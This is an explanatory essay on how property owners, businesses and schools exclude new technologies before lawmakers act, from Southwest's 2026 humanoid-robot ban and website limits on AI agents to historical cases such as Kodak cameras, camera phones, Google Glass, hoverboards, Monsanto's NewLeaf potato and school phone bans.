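# Private bans on AI agents and robots before legislation

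## What is informal exclusion, and where does the power to exclude come from?

In May 2026 Southwest Airlines, one of the largest US carriers, banned human-like and animal-like robots from its flights, both in the cabin and as checked baggage. *Southwest Airlines is banning humanoid and animal-like robots from its flights* (Tolomia, 2026) links the rule to a Dallas entrepreneur who had flown home from Las Vegas with a three-and-a-half-foot-tall humanoid robot in a seat he had paid for.

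The airline acted on its own authority, so its rule is an example of informal exclusion, in which an owner, institution or business chooses not to admit, use or buy a technology without being required to by statute. A gatekeeper is anyone who can refuse entry to a place, network, website or market. Restaurants, schools, employers and online shops are all gatekeepers, and in 2026 some of them are turning away AI products before lawmakers have decided anything about them.

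"Informal" describes where the decision to exclude comes from, not how much force it has. A landowner can refuse a visitor without anyone's approval, and if the visitor will not leave, the police and the courts will back the landowner.

A statute works differently, because it binds everyone in its territory. Moe and Andrews report in *Make Room for Robots* that Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson have banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes. A robot company cannot avoid those bans by finding a landlord who allows robots. Regulations are rules that an agency makes under a statute, such as the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for drones. Voluntary standards are technical rules that companies choose to follow. The International Organization for Standardization has a draft series, ISO 4448, on how sidewalk robots should behave around pedestrians, but Moe and Andrews note that it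 has no direct legal force in the United States. Such a standard excludes nobody until someone with the power to exclude adopts it, such as a city in its permits or a shopping mall in its house rules.

Public bodies are hard to classify in this scheme because a public school, court or transit authority belongs to the state but also runs a building and decides what may enter it. Moe and Andrews call such places, along with privately owned malls, semipublic, meaning that people may enter, but on the institution's terms. When a public school bans a device from its classrooms before any general law does, it acts much as a private owner would, but it is subject to constitutional limits that mostly do not apply to a mall.

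### Four sources of the power

Property gives the broadest power to exclude. A customer is in a shop by the owner's permission, and one who stays after the owner withdraws it is a trespasser. A café owner who tells someone to take off a pair of camera glasses or leave is relying on this rule. Strahilevitz (2006), in *Information Asymmetries and the Rights to Exclude*, describes the right as good against the entire world, so it applies even to people who never agreed to anything. The First Amendment Coalition's *Can businesses ban Google Glass?* (2014) applied the same reasoning to Google's early camera headset and concluded that a business could forbid customers to wear the device, not just to record with it, because free-speech law restricts private businesses far less than it restricts the government.

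Contract reaches fewer people because it binds only those who agree, but it can regulate them in more detail and at a distance. Tickets, leases and terms of service (the contract a website or business sets as a condition of use) all work this way. For instance, a concert-ticket site can forbid automated purchases in its terms and close the account of a customer who makes them.

An employer can exclude AI agents both because it owns the laptops and the network and because it can give its staff instructions. A bank, for example, can forbid employees to install an AI assistant on office machines and discipline anyone who does.

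The fourth source is purchasing. A hospital can decline to buy a robot, or a supermarket to stock a gadget. The maker loses the sale, but nobody has trespassed or broken a promise. Losing a larger buyer hurts the maker more, which is why Moe and Andrews urge cities to use their contracts as leverage, for example by demanding incident reports and limits on the data that robots keep about passers-by.

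Technical barriers make these powers effective. A turnstile, a password or software that blocks new programs on a work laptop gives no one a right to exclude, but it spares the gatekeeper from having to notice each breach and confront the person responsible. A request without a barrier is much weaker. For example, many websites publish a file named robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors may fetch, but programs can ignore it.

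### When the uninvited guest is software

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks, such as shopping or completing forms, with little supervision. The user gives it a goal, such as finding the cheapest replacement part for a dishwasher. The model reads a web page, chooses an action such as clicking a link or filling in a field, reads the result and chooses again, until it has finished the job or needs the user's approval. A user-directed agent does this for one person, often in that person's browser and account. A crawler, by contrast, automatically collects web pages in bulk for a company.

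Bans on user-directed agents are odder than bans on crawlers, which exclude strangers in a fairly ordinary way. The site welcomes the customer, who has an account and may have shopped there for years, but objects to her sending software in her place. It is not obvious whether her permission to use the site also covers her agent, which is a question for computer-access law. She can still shop by hand, so the ban is milder than excluding her, unless she can't use the site without the agent.

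Robots are also easier to detect than software agents. Staff at an airport gate can see that a robot has arrived. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, an essay on how to regulate the internet, described a similar difference between shops and websites in the sale of pornography to children. A child who walks into a shop is visibly a child, and disguises are expensive and not very good. To a website, he wrote, "all requests are equal". A website has a similar problem with an agent working inside a customer's browser. The agent's requests arrive from her machine and under her name, so the site has to look for subtler signs that she is not the one clicking.

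### Why ban the whole device?

A restaurant owner who dislikes secret filming could forbid it, or could forbid smart glasses, which have a camera and microphone and are now usually linked to an AI assistant. Banning the glasses is a much cruder rule, but property theory offers a good explanation of why a sensible owner might still prefer it.

Smith (2002), in *Exclusion versus Governance*, places property rules on a spectrum between two strategies. Under exclusion, the law relies on a rough proxy for use, typically a boundary, and leaves finer decisions to the owner. Under governance, rules regulate particular activities. One of Smith's examples, which Strahilevitz quotes, is a village where herdsmen may graze only so many animals at certain times. House rules involve the same choice. Strahilevitz treats a restaurant's smoking ban as governance because the restaurant lets people in and then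 regulates what they do.

Exclusion is easy to state and check, but it blocks harmless uses along with harmful ones. Governance allows the harmless uses, but someone has to write the rules, explain them, watch for breaches and settle disputes. On this account, precision is worth this work when a great deal is at stake, and otherwise a blunt rule is good enough.

Southwest Airlines' *Can I bring a robot onboard?* bans human-like and animal-like robots "regardless of size or purpose". Other robots, including toys, are allowed if they fit in a carry-on-size bag and meet the battery restrictions. Airlines with such bans cited potential safety concerns, according to CBS News' *Airlines are banning humanoid robots from flights. Why?* An employee can tell in a second or two whether a robot looks like a person or an animal, though that resemblance is a poor measure of danger.

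Sarnoff (2024) distinguishes the effort of learning a rule from the effort of applying it. "Keep out unless the owner agrees" is easy to learn, but it is easy to apply only where people can readily tell where the boundary is and whether the owner has consented. Sarnoff argues that the law sometimes lowers information costs by restricting exclusion. Applying the rule is fairly easy at an airport gate but harder for a customer whose agent checks the price of a kettle at forty shops, each with its own terms of service, because neither she nor the agent's maker can easily find out which shops have consented.

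Strahilevitz starts from a different information problem, which is that owners don't know enough about the people who want to enter. He divides the right to exclude into four forms. The hermit's right keeps everyone out, and hardly any business needs it. The bouncer's right admits some people and refuses others. An "exclusionary vibe" is a message about who will feel welcome, and an "exclusionary amenity" is a costly shared feature that people the owner doesn't want will not want to pay for.

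Strahilevitz's running example is a property developer who wants sociable residents. Interviewing every buyer would be slow, and applicants could pretend to be sociable. So the developer names the building Social Butterfly Place to deter introverts, or adds playgrounds, dog runs and a clubhouse and bills every household for them. Strahilevitz generalises this into his central claim, that owners will tend to rely on signals and let visitors sort themselves when visitors know something about themselves that the owner cannot easily discover, but will act as bouncers and screen visitors directly when the information is easy to get.

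In the restaurant example, whether a customer intends to film the next table is the kind of private fact Strahilevitz has in mind. Staff can't find out by asking, and they can't watch everyone who wears the glasses through dinner. Banning the device makes the bouncer's job easy again, because staff only have to see whether a customer is wearing the glasses.

Applying Strahilevitz's argument to gadgets stretches it somewhat, since he writes about sorting people. But a gadget ban fits his observation that owners can prevent unwanted uses by refusing the people likely to engage in them, so they don't have to police everyone inside. The First Amendment Coalition similarly answered, on practical grounds, that a total ban on wearing the headset may be the only reasonable way for a business to make sure that nobody records.

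The sign on the door also has some effect even when staff don't enforce it. Strahilevitz remarks that a "Beware of Dog" sign can work as well as a fence even where there is no dog. Likewise, some customers who read "no smart glasses" will put theirs away even though nobody would have checked.

The ban's obvious drawback is that it also excludes diners who only want a menu translated. It also relies on a visible proxy, so it will weaken as camera glasses come to look like ordinary glasses.

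Websites that want to keep agents out are often more like the developer than the restaurant. A site that cannot tell an agent from a customer gets little use from a bouncer's right. It can still post a notice in robots.txt or its terms of service, but it then relies on the agent's maker or user to keep the agent away. Strahilevitz adds that governments can change an owner's strategy by changing what the owner can find out. Residents' associations in the United States began to bar registered sex offenders from buying homes after states made the registers public. A law requiring AI agents to identify themselves might similarly help websites bar them directly.

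### Compliance without courts

Most people obey house rules, and very few disputes over them reach a judge. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, the classic study of how this can work, Ellickson (1986) interviewed landowners in Shasta County, in rural northern California, about what they did when a neighbour's cattle strayed onto their land.

He chose the county because its legal rule varied from place to place. In "open range", a rancher was generally not liable for damage by cattle that wandered onto unfenced land. In "closed range", the rancher was strictly liable, meaning liable even without carelessness. The county board could switch an area from open to closed. If the law were driving behaviour, neighbours in open range should have handled stray cattle differently from neighbours in closed range.

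Most ranchers in Shasta County, California, thought that an owner should keep animals off a neighbour's grass, in open and closed range alike. Neighbours put up with small losses, telephoned the owner and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. They gossiped about persistent offenders first, then threatened to shoot or injure the animals, and a few people carried out these threats. In most years the county's courts received no lawsuits over straying livestock, and an adjuster at the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall a single rancher's claim for trespass damage in twenty years. Ellickson (1991), in *Order without Law*, used the county to develop a general theory that people largely govern themselves through informal norms.

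The informal system in Shasta County relied on neighbours who dealt with one another over water, fences and the volunteer fire department, and who expected to go on doing so for years. It worked less well where those conditions were missing. A rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis had been in the county only about a decade and did not much care what people thought of him. After gossip and a complaint to the cattlemen's association failed, his neighbours petitioned the county to change the law.

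Bans on technology vary a lot in how well norms can enforce them. A regular at a neighbourhood bar will probably take off his smart glasses when asked, because the bartender knows him and he wants to come back. Someone whose agent visits a website once has no such reason to comply, and the site owner cannot gossip about a visitor whom nobody can identify. Norms could still have some influence on the companies that make agents, even where they have none on users, because there are fewer companies, they deal with the large websites repeatedly, and they have reputations to lose.

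Lessig's essay describes four constraints on behaviour. Law threatens punishment, norms work through other people's disapproval, and markets work through price. The fourth is architecture, meaning the built and physical world and, online, the software and hardware that he calls code. The four can reinforce one another or compete, and a person faces their combined effect.

The café owner can rely on trespass law to enforce the ban on glasses, and the stares of other customers may help. Market pressure can work against the ban. In a 2014 answer, the First Amendment Coalition pointed out that customers could take their business elsewhere, and that if the headset became popular, businesses might have no choice but to accept it. Architecture adds little to a café's power to exclude, but it can provide nearly all of a website's, because a visitor without the password cannot get in, whatever they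 think of the rules.

Lessig also argues that the internet's architecture is designed, so companies can change it and governments can push them to do so. Telling an agent from a customer is therefore hard only because of how current software works, and it could become easier or harder as that software changes.

### Limits on the right to refuse

The law limits gatekeepers' power to exclude. The common law gave owners wide discretion over whom to admit, with a large exception for common carriers, which transport the public for hire. Strahilevitz explains that their monopoly position justified heavy restrictions on their right to refuse. Courts and legislatures have since imposed anti-discrimination duties on owners without a monopoly, so a landlord or shopkeeper cannot turn people away because of their race or religion. These rules protect people rather than devices, so although an airline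 is a common carrier, a ban on robots still leaves their owners free to fly. A ban on a device is open to challenge mainly when somebody needs it, and the First Amendment Coalition's 2014 answer already included a probable exception for a headset that a customer needed because of a disability.

The number of associations that adopt a ban can matter too. In 2001 a New Jersey appeals court upheld a residents' association's ban on selling homes to the highest-risk class of registered sex offenders, who then numbered about eighty in the state. Strahilevitz recounts that the judges worried about what would happen if most associations in the state copied the rule, and said they would reconsider the question if the people it excluded had too few places left to live.

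## What happened when owners and buyers shut out earlier technologies before the law acted?

The judges in New Jersey worried about what would happen if everyone copied a private rule. That nearly happened in late 2015, when almost every airline refused hoverboards within a few months. Gyms in the United States also rushed to restrict camera phones in 2003, but within a few years most new phones had cameras and the restrictions were hard to apply. These two cases, along with the Kodak camera, Google Glass and a genetically modified potato, give some idea of when a product can survive being refused by owners or buyers.

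### The Kodak camera, from 1888

George Eastman received a patent for his Kodak camera on 4 September 1888. It cost $25, including a case and enough film for a hundred pictures, according to American Heritage's *1888 One Hundred Years Ago* (2024). That is over $700 in today's money, and many of the early cameras went to reporters. This helps explain why PetaPixel's *How the Kodak Brownie Changed Privacy Rights Forever* (2021) traces the first loud complaints to the rich and prominent.

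The law professor Ryan Calo told Smithsonian magazine that a studio photographer needed the sitter's agreement and cooperation. A stranger with a hand-held camera could take a picture without either. One beach resort posted a notice forbidding the use of Kodaks on the beach because men with cameras were prowling for women bathing, according to a history quoted in the blog post *Camera fiends*. The Washington Monument, a federal site rather than a private one, banned Kodaks altogether for a time. It is unclear how soon after 1888 either ban began or how long it lasted.

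Eastman's company did not need to make concessions. By the end of the century it was spending $750,000 a year on advertising, and by 1905 it had sold 1.2 million cameras, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*. Newspapers that warned readers to "beware the Kodak" also paid twice as much for pictures taken without the subject's knowledge as for studio portraits. A resort could protect bathers on its own beach but had no power over the street outside or the people who bought the pictures.

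The law developed slowly and went in a different direction. In December 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, argued in the *Harvard Law Review* for a legal right to privacy, and they named instantaneous photographs among the threats to it. In 1902 New York's highest court refused to recognise such a right in a case brought by Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose face a flour company had used in an advertisement posted 25,000 times around her home town. After a public outcry, New York's legislature in 1903 prohibited using a person's likeness in advertising or trade without written consent. Georgia's supreme court soon recognised a similar right, and nearly every other state eventually followed.

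The New York statute would not have protected the women on the beach, because it restricted what businesses did with pictures and left people free to take them. It also did not help Alton Parker, the judge who wrote the opinion against Roberson, when he complained about photographers during his run for president. Roberson wrote to remind him that he had no right to be left alone by them. The scandal that led the legislature to act was also about advertising, so there is little reason to think that the resorts' bans did much to bring about the statute.

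### Camera phones, around 2003

US phone companies began selling cheap camera phones in large numbers around the start of 2003, and some gyms were restricting them by July. The Sports Club, an upscale chain, confined phone use to the lobby, and Gold's Gym was drafting a rule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In gyms, few are smiling for the camera*. The newspaper asked a sample of larger clubs in the area about misuse and found no examples. Another chain pre-emptively banned the phones from the locker rooms of all 84 clubs, according to Athletic Business' *Technology Advances Complicate Cell Phone, iPod Usage in Locker Rooms*.

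The Taipei Times (2003) reported that some of these gyms began considering the issue because journalists asked about it, rather than because of any particular incident. They hesitated to ban phones outright because members used them to stay in touch with children and work.

Employers worried more about trade secrets. Samsung Electronics decided in 2003 to ban camera phones from its workplaces, according to a report reposted on the mailing list Information Security News. It had to exempt its factory in Gumi, where staff made the phones. Few other companies seem to have gone so far. In ASIS International's *When a Picture's Worth a Thousand Worries* (2004), the labour lawyer Michael Bertoncini said he had seen few firms change their information-security policies, and most of the businesses that had acted were health clubs and hospitals, where people undress.

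Businesses often enforced their bans less harshly than their signs threatened. Bazooka's Showgirls, a strip club in Kansas City, warned customers that it would crush camera phones with a sledgehammer. The owner told a reporter that he had never smashed one and that staff "just tell them to put them away", according to CBS News.

Market analysts at Gartner forecast that by 2006 more than 80% of mobile phones shipped in the United States and western Europe would have cameras. Gartner's Ken Dulaney thought that most organisations lacked the staff or money to inspect people effectively. He advised them to set up secure zones with strict rules and give staff guidelines everywhere else, according to Pinsent Masons' *Do workplaces need camera phone guidance?*

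There is little direct evidence of gyms and employers repealing their bans, because they don't announce such changes. But once most phones had cameras, banning camera phones meant banning most phones, which gym members would not have accepted. Athletic Business reports that gym managers still thought it obvious that they should forbid cameras in locker rooms, but found the rule harder to write once phones and music players contained them. Owners who had banned a device therefore had to regulate how people used it instead.

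Legislators took the same approach. In December 2003, Chicago's city council was considering a ban on using camera phones in public bathrooms, locker rooms and showers, according to eWeek's *Chicago Targets Camera Phones* (2003). A year later, Congress passed the Video Voyeurism Prevention Act of 2004, which made it a crime to photograph or film a person's private areas without consent where that person reasonably expects privacy. The act covers any camera but applies only in places under special federal jurisdiction, such as federal land. Gyms may have drawn attention to the problem, but it predated camera phones. The Los Angeles Times reported that Washington State's supreme court had overturned the convictions of two men for filming up women's skirts, and that the case led to new legislation in 2003.

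### Google Glass, 2013 to 2015

Google Glass was a headset with a camera, a processor and a stamp-sized screen, mounted on the edge of an eyeglass frame. Google sold it for $1,500, first to selected "Explorers" from 15 April 2013 and then to the US public from 15 May 2014, according to FutureFive New Zealand (2015).

In March 2013, before anyone could buy Google Glass, the 5 Point Cafe in Seattle became the first bar to ban it, announcing the decision on Facebook. The owner, Dave Meinert, admitted in MyNorthwest's *Seattle bar steps up as first to ban Google glasses* (2013) that the ban was partly a joke to get a reaction. It was also partly serious, because the bar already stopped people from filming or photographing customers who did not want it.

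Casinos worried instead that a poker player could use Google Glass to broadcast his cards to a confederate. By early June 2013, Caesars Entertainment and MGM Resorts had told security staff to have gamblers take the headset off, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas casinos, others ban gamblers from using Google Glass* reported. British cinemas followed in 2014 out of concern about secret recording.

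The casino bans on Google Glass were only partly private. Caesars said that gaming regulations already prohibited computers and recording devices during play. New Jersey's gaming regulator issued a directive on 3 June 2013. *Casinos ban gamblers from using Google Glass* (Parry, 2013) described it as an order to Atlantic City's twelve casinos, while The Next Web said it gave them authority to impose a ban. A week later, Nevada's regulator only encouraged casinos to prohibit the headset, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Gaming regulators caution casinos about Google Glass* (2013). The episode led to no general US statute on camera glasses.

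Google responded to the casino bans by saying that it was thinking carefully about the design and that its early users would help shape the technology. It kept the camera. It began a workplace programme in April 2014 and stopped selling the headset to consumers on 19 January 2015.

The bans on Google Glass came before the product failed, but the evidence that they caused the failure is weak. Reuters contacted sixteen developers of Glass apps for *Google Glass future clouded as some early believers lose faith* (2014). Nine had stopped work or abandoned their projects, mostly because of a lack of customers or the device's limitations, and three more had switched from consumers to businesses. Tom Frencel, whose company had put a Glass game on hold, said that there was "no market at this point". Second-hand headsets were selling for as little as half the list price. Some developers also took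 the lack of a launch date as a sign that Google still regarded Glass as an experiment.

Google's own explanations are similar. Its chief financial officer, Patrick Pichette, told investors in January 2015 that Glass had not been able to "hit its hurdles", as Voice of America's *Despite Glass Failings, Google Defends License to Spend* reported. Ten years later, co-founder Sergey Brin blamed his ignorance of electronics supply chains and the difficulty of reaching a reasonable price, according to Engadget's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin admits to 'mistakes' over Google Glass*. Executives have some reason to blame manufacturing rather than public dislike of their product, so the developers' answers are better evidence.

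It is more plausible that the bans reduced demand indirectly, by giving the headset a bad reputation. Wearers attracted stares and jokes, and people who disliked the camera called them "Glassholes". A bar that made the news by banning the headset before its release may have contributed to this reputation. But dislike of being filmed led to both the jokes and many of the bans, so it is hard to say how much the bans added. The headset was also expensive, and one owner called it "super nerdy", so it could easily have failed without the bans.

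Google kept selling Glass to businesses after January 2015. CrowdOptic, a company that used the headset as a portable computer for surgeons and others, was already working with 19 US hospitals in late 2014. A hospital that had chosen the headset would let its staff wear it. Glass's survival in such places could mean that bans hurt it elsewhere, but a simpler explanation is that surgeons had a use for it and most consumers did not. The bans were probably a minor cause of the withdrawal.

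### Hoverboards, winter 2015 to 2016

A hoverboard is a two-wheeled, battery-powered board that the rider steers by shifting weight. Hoverboards were among the most popular presents of the 2015 US holiday season, and some of their lithium-ion batteries caught fire. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates consumer goods, received reports of 52 fires between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016, with more than $2 million in property damage, according to UL (2016), a company that tests products and writes safety standards.

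Gatekeepers were already banning hoverboards by 11 December 2015, when *One of the Most Popular Tech Toys Is Getting Banned* (Morris, 2015) described the bans. Almost every airline had banned them by the end of the year. Universities, including public ones, followed in December and January. *Colleges tell students to leave their hoverboards at home* (Binkley, 2016) reported that they were worried about falls and collisions as well as fires. In Britain the law came first, because prosecutors had already declared that riding a hoverboard on a road or pavement was illegal.

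Many retailers were still selling hoverboards after airlines and campuses had banned them, according to In Compliance's *CPSC and UL Warn Consumers That Hoverboards are Not Certified*. No safety standard for hoverboards existed at that point, though some boards carried misleading UL marks. Airline employees could recognise a hoverboard but could not judge its battery, even from the label, so refusing all hoverboards was the only practical rule.

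UL then published a voluntary standard, UL 2272, for the boards' electrical systems. In February 2016 the CPSC wrote to the industry that it would consider boards defective if they did not meet the standard, according to Becker Law's *Hoverboards Deemed Unsafe by Government*. Fortune (2016) reported that companies selling such boards risked seizure of the goods and civil or criminal penalties.

Makers could meet the standard by redesigning the product. In May 2016, Ninebot became the first to obtain the new certification (Fox News). On 6 July, ten companies recalled about 500,000 older hoverboards (Canadian Manufacturing, *500,000 hoverboards recalled in U.S*). Swagway, which made more than half of them, offered owners a repair or a credit towards a certified model (CPSC, *Swagway Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards*, 2016).

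The CPSC might well have acted without the airlines' example, since it had its own reports of fires. The private bans were useful mainly because they came earlier, keeping hoverboards out of aircraft and some dormitories for at least two months before the CPSC's letter and about seven months before the recall. They could not prevent fires from boards charging at home, and the fires the CPSC counted destroyed two houses.

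### Monsanto's NewLeaf potato, 1995 to 2001

Buyers, rather than owners of premises, shut out the NewLeaf potato. Monsanto, an American agricultural company, launched it in 1995. It carried a bacterial gene that made the plant toxic to the Colorado potato beetle, so farmers could spray much less insecticide. Health Canada had no objection to it as food, according to the agency's *Safety Assessment of Potatoes Resistant to the Colorado Potato Beetle*. US farmers planted 10,000 acres of it in 1996 and about 50,000 in 1999, out of roughly a million acres of potatoes.

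In November 1999 McCain, the world's largest processor of frozen potatoes, announced that it would stop buying genetically modified ones. A spokesman cited months of consumer pressure, according to the Bangor Daily News' *NatureMark facility raised insect-resistent potatoes*. By April 2000 McDonald's was quietly telling its French fry suppliers to stop using Monsanto's NewLeaf potato, Kilman (2000) reported in *Monsanto's Biotech Spud Is Being Pulled from the Fryer at Fast-Food Chain*. J.R. Simplot, one of those suppliers, told its farmers to stop growing the potato, and the snack maker Frito-Lay did the same.

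One large grower, Ronald Offutt, dropped NewLeaf, a genetically modified potato, without being told to. Procter & Gamble, which bought his potato flakes for Pringles, had only asked how long it would take him to switch to supplying only conventional potatoes. About a fifth of his company's crop had been genetically modified the year before.

Most food executives thought the technology was safe, according to Kilman. They were protecting themselves against customers' unease, which they may have overestimated. In 1999 Monsanto advertised fresh NewLeaf potatoes in grocery stores on Prince Edward Island, where pesticide run-off had killed fish. Shoppers bought the entire crop at a premium, a choice that people eating fries in restaurants never had.

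Monsanto confirmed in March 2001 that it would stop selling the seed after that spring, although no regulator had withdrawn its approval. It offered to buy back some of the seed growers had already bought. Growers could still legally plant other seed they held because the varieties remained registered in Canada, according to IATP, a farm-policy organisation.

Like Google Glass, NewLeaf had other weaknesses. Kilman (2001), in *Monsanto's Genetically Modified Potatoes Find Slim Market, Despite Repelling Bugs*, reported that it never captured more than 5% of the seed potato market and that many farmers would not pay Monsanto's premium during a glut. Kadoić Balaško, Mikac and colleagues (2020), in *Modern Techniques in Colorado Potato Beetle Control and Resistance Management*, add that an effective new insecticide, imidacloprid, came out around the same time. Farmers also had to plant ordinary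 potatoes alongside NewLeaf to keep the beetles from becoming resistant. The industry could not reliably test for modified potatoes or keep them separate from ordinary ones, which spoiled a plan to offer customers both kinds.

These weaknesses probably limited NewLeaf's spread, but they do not explain the timing of its collapse very well. The insecticide and the planting rules had been around for years while farmers planted more of the potato. Accounts differ on whether plantings peaked in 1998 or 1999, so a slight decline may have begun before McCain's announcement, but the steep fall came afterwards. Kilman reported in 2001 that acreage shrank by about half in 2000, while *Monsanto drops its biotech potato* puts the fall in output at about 80%. Dave Hammond, who had managed Monsanto's seed operation in Maine, said that farmers "weren't buying it because their customers wouldn't buy it",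 according to CropChoice's *Monsanto Closes East Coast Seed Potato Plant*.

The refusal also lasted for years. In 2011 processors were still asking Jim Tiede, an Idaho farmer who had once grown NewLeaf, for a certificate that his fields were free of the gene, according to PotatoPro's *Idaho growers eye BASF's new GM potato* (2011). When Simplot later won US approval for its own modified potato, McDonald's and Frito-Lay said they would not use it either, as Robinson reported for GMWatch, a site that campaigns against such crops.

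### Comparing the five cases

The table compares the cases on five factors that might affect whether a private ban lasts. The entries are judgements, and some changed during the episode.

| Case | How easily could gatekeepers detect it? | What did refusal cost them? | How concentrated were they? | Did users have a substitute? | Could the maker fix the complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak camera | Easily, if someone was holding it | Little | Scattered resorts and monuments | Studio portraits, but not for snapshots | No, since quick pictures were its purpose |
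| Camera phone | Phone easily, camera less so | Little at first, then a lot | Scattered gyms and employers | Plain phones, until they became scarce | Only by leaving out the camera |
| Google Glass | Headset easily, recording hardly at all | Little, since few people wore it | Scattered bars, but a few large casino companies | A smartphone, for most purposes | Partly, by removing or restricting the camera |
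| Hoverboard | Board easily, unsafe battery hardly at all | Little | Airlines few and nearly unanimous, shops divided | Walking or cycling | Yes, with a safer electrical system |
| NewLeaf potato | Only by testing or by asking growers | Little | A few very large buyers | Ordinary potatoes and a new insecticide | No, since the gene was the product |

The best-supported factor in whether a ban lasts is how hard the technology is to refuse, because food companies faced the same complaint about two crops at once, dropping modified potatoes but mostly keeping modified soybeans. Kilman attributed the difference in 2000 to the fact that nearly all potatoes were still conventional, whereas modified soybeans made up half of the US crop and went into many more foods. BioCentury's *Simplot stops purchase of GM potatoes* (2000) reports that only about 4% of the potatoes Simplot bought in 1999 were modified.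 Similarly, refusing camera phones was easy for a gym in 2003 but became difficult once most members owned one. A ban is therefore easiest to sustain while a technology is rare, so an early wave of bans is weak evidence that they will last.

Concentration among buyers mattered a lot for NewLeaf. About 49% of US potatoes became French fries and another 11% became chips, so a handful of companies could take away most of a grower's market. But the airlines were nearly as united against hoverboards, and people kept buying them. The important difference is probably that airlines could only keep hoverboards off their planes, and people could still ride them at home, while McDonald's and McCain controlled farmers' access to the people who ate the potatoes. Farmers who could not sell the crop had no reason to buy the seed.

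Ease of detection mattered less than one might expect. Buyers excluded NewLeaf potatoes more thoroughly than anyone excluded Glass, even though nobody can recognise a NewLeaf potato by sight and Glass was visible on the wearer's face. The buyers held growers responsible for what was in their fields. This works when whoever imposes the ban has a contract with someone who knows whether the banned product is present and would lose a lot by lying. A bar has no such leverage over a customer who visits once.

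Hoverboards are the only case in which makers could fix what people complained about without giving up the product's purpose, and the only one in which a technical standard let them back into the market. It is hard to imagine a similar standard for the Kodak, because people objected to its basic function, taking photographs.

This comparison rests on five cases and five factors, and with so few cases almost any factor can seem decisive. The outcomes were also known before anyone filled in the table, which makes it easy to find a pattern that fits them. The comparison also doesn't show how often private bans succeed, because people remember these cases for the dramatic events that followed, such as a recall, a famous failure or a new legal right. If a restaurant banned some gadget in 1995 and gave up a month later, probably nobody wrote it down. Successful refusals can disappear from the record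 too, for instance when a large buyer privately tells a maker that it isn't interested and the product never goes on sale. The remembered cases could therefore make private bans look either stronger or weaker than they usually are. A fairer test would follow every new device on sale in a given year, including the ones nobody objected to.

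## Why do schools ban a technology, lift the ban and impose it again?

Most American schools that have banned phones or chatbots are public, and voters can replace the people in charge. But a district that bans them before any statute requires it to is relying on its own authority over its buildings, laptops and network.

Schools reverse their technology rules unusually often. American schools restricted phones, relaxed the rules and restricted phones again over about forty years. The two largest districts, New York City and Los Angeles, did the same with AI chatbots in less than four years. Parents were a major influence both times, pressing schools to allow phones again and, about two decades later, to ban chatbots.

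### Phones, from pagers to state laws

In the 1980s schools worried about pagers, pocket receivers that beep and show a caller's number. Officials associated them with drug dealing, and by the end of the decade many districts and several states, including Maryland and New Jersey, had banned pupils from carrying them. Some of these rules also covered mobile phones, but hardly any pupils owned one, so the rules caused families little inconvenience.

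States began to repeal their bans on phones in schools as phones became cheap and as many parents, after the Columbine High School shootings in 1999 and the attacks of 11 September 2001, wanted to be able to reach their children during the day. In federal surveys, the share of public schools that prohibited phone use fell from about 91% in 2009–10 to about 66% in 2015–16. New York City kept an outright ban until 2015. Schools with metal detectors enforced it most strictly, and some of their pupils paid about a dollar a day to leave their phones in vans parked outside.

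Even where a rule existed, much depended on the teacher. *Cell Phone Policies in Schools* (Prinstein and Evans, 2026), a peer-reviewed survey of the research, reports that phone restrictions were still largely up to individual teachers in 2018.

Legislatures led much of the second wave. Florida passed the first of the new statewide laws in 2023, according to Ballotpedia News' *Kansas becomes thirty-third state to enact a K-12 cellphone ban* (2026). In June 2024, Education Week (2024) counted three states with statewide bans or restrictions, while the Los Angeles and New York districts were preparing their own rules. By the start of the 2025–26 school year, 31 states had acted, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Cellphone Policies in K-12 Schools* (2026). *Which States Ban or Restrict Cellphones in Schools?* (Prothero, Langreo and Klein, 2024; last updated 26 October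 2026) lists at least 40 states, plus the District of Columbia, that require districts to ban or restrict phones.

Other counts differ because people define a ban differently. In March 2026 Ballotpedia News counted 33 states that ban phones in schools and 41 that have some law about them.

Florida legislated before the two largest districts brought back their restrictions, and many state laws leave the details to districts, so the state laws did not simply grow out of district bans. In July 2025, Education Week (2025) found 27 states that told districts to write their own restrictions within limits set by law, and only four with a single policy for every school. Even a law that leaves the details to districts probably helps a principal, who can tell an angry parent that the state requires the rule.

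Pennsylvania's law, which the governor signed on 26 October 2026, goes further by barring pupils from having or using personal mobile devices at any point in the school day, including lunch and recess. Schools must comply by the start of the 2027–28 school year. The law also covers private schools (Greenwood, 2026, *Map shows states banning phones in classrooms as Pennsylvania signs bill*), so they will no longer be able to choose to allow phones at lunch. It permits exceptions for documented medical, disability and special-education needs, among others.

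### What phone bans do for pupils

The best-known evidence for phone bans comes from England. In *Ill Communication*, Beland and Murphy (2016) asked 91 schools in four English cities when they had introduced restrictions, and compared exam results before and after with results at schools that had not yet changed their rules. Scores rose by about 0.07 standard deviations on average, enough to move a middle-ranked pupil past about 3% of the others. Low-achieving pupils gained roughly twice as much, and high achievers hardly gained. Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors (2020) found no improvement in a similar study of Swedish secondary schools.

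Florida's 2023 law was harder to study because it applied to every school at once. In *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, Figlio and Özek (2025) studied a large urban district there. They used data on phone activity in each school building to identify the schools where pupils had used phones most before the ban, then compared them with schools where use had been light. Any effect of the ban should have been larger in the heavy-use schools.

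Suspensions rose at first after the ban, especially among Black pupils, and began to fall after the first year. Test scores improved only in the second year, by roughly one percentile. Unexcused absences also fell, which may explain much of the gain in scores.

Goodyear and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Regional Health – Europe*, studied mental wellbeing instead. They compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English secondary schools, 20 that restricted phones and 10 that allowed them. Wellbeing was about the same in both groups. Pupils at the restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school hours, but the researchers found no clear difference over the whole day. The study observed pupils at one point in time, so it cannot show what would happen if a school changed its policy.

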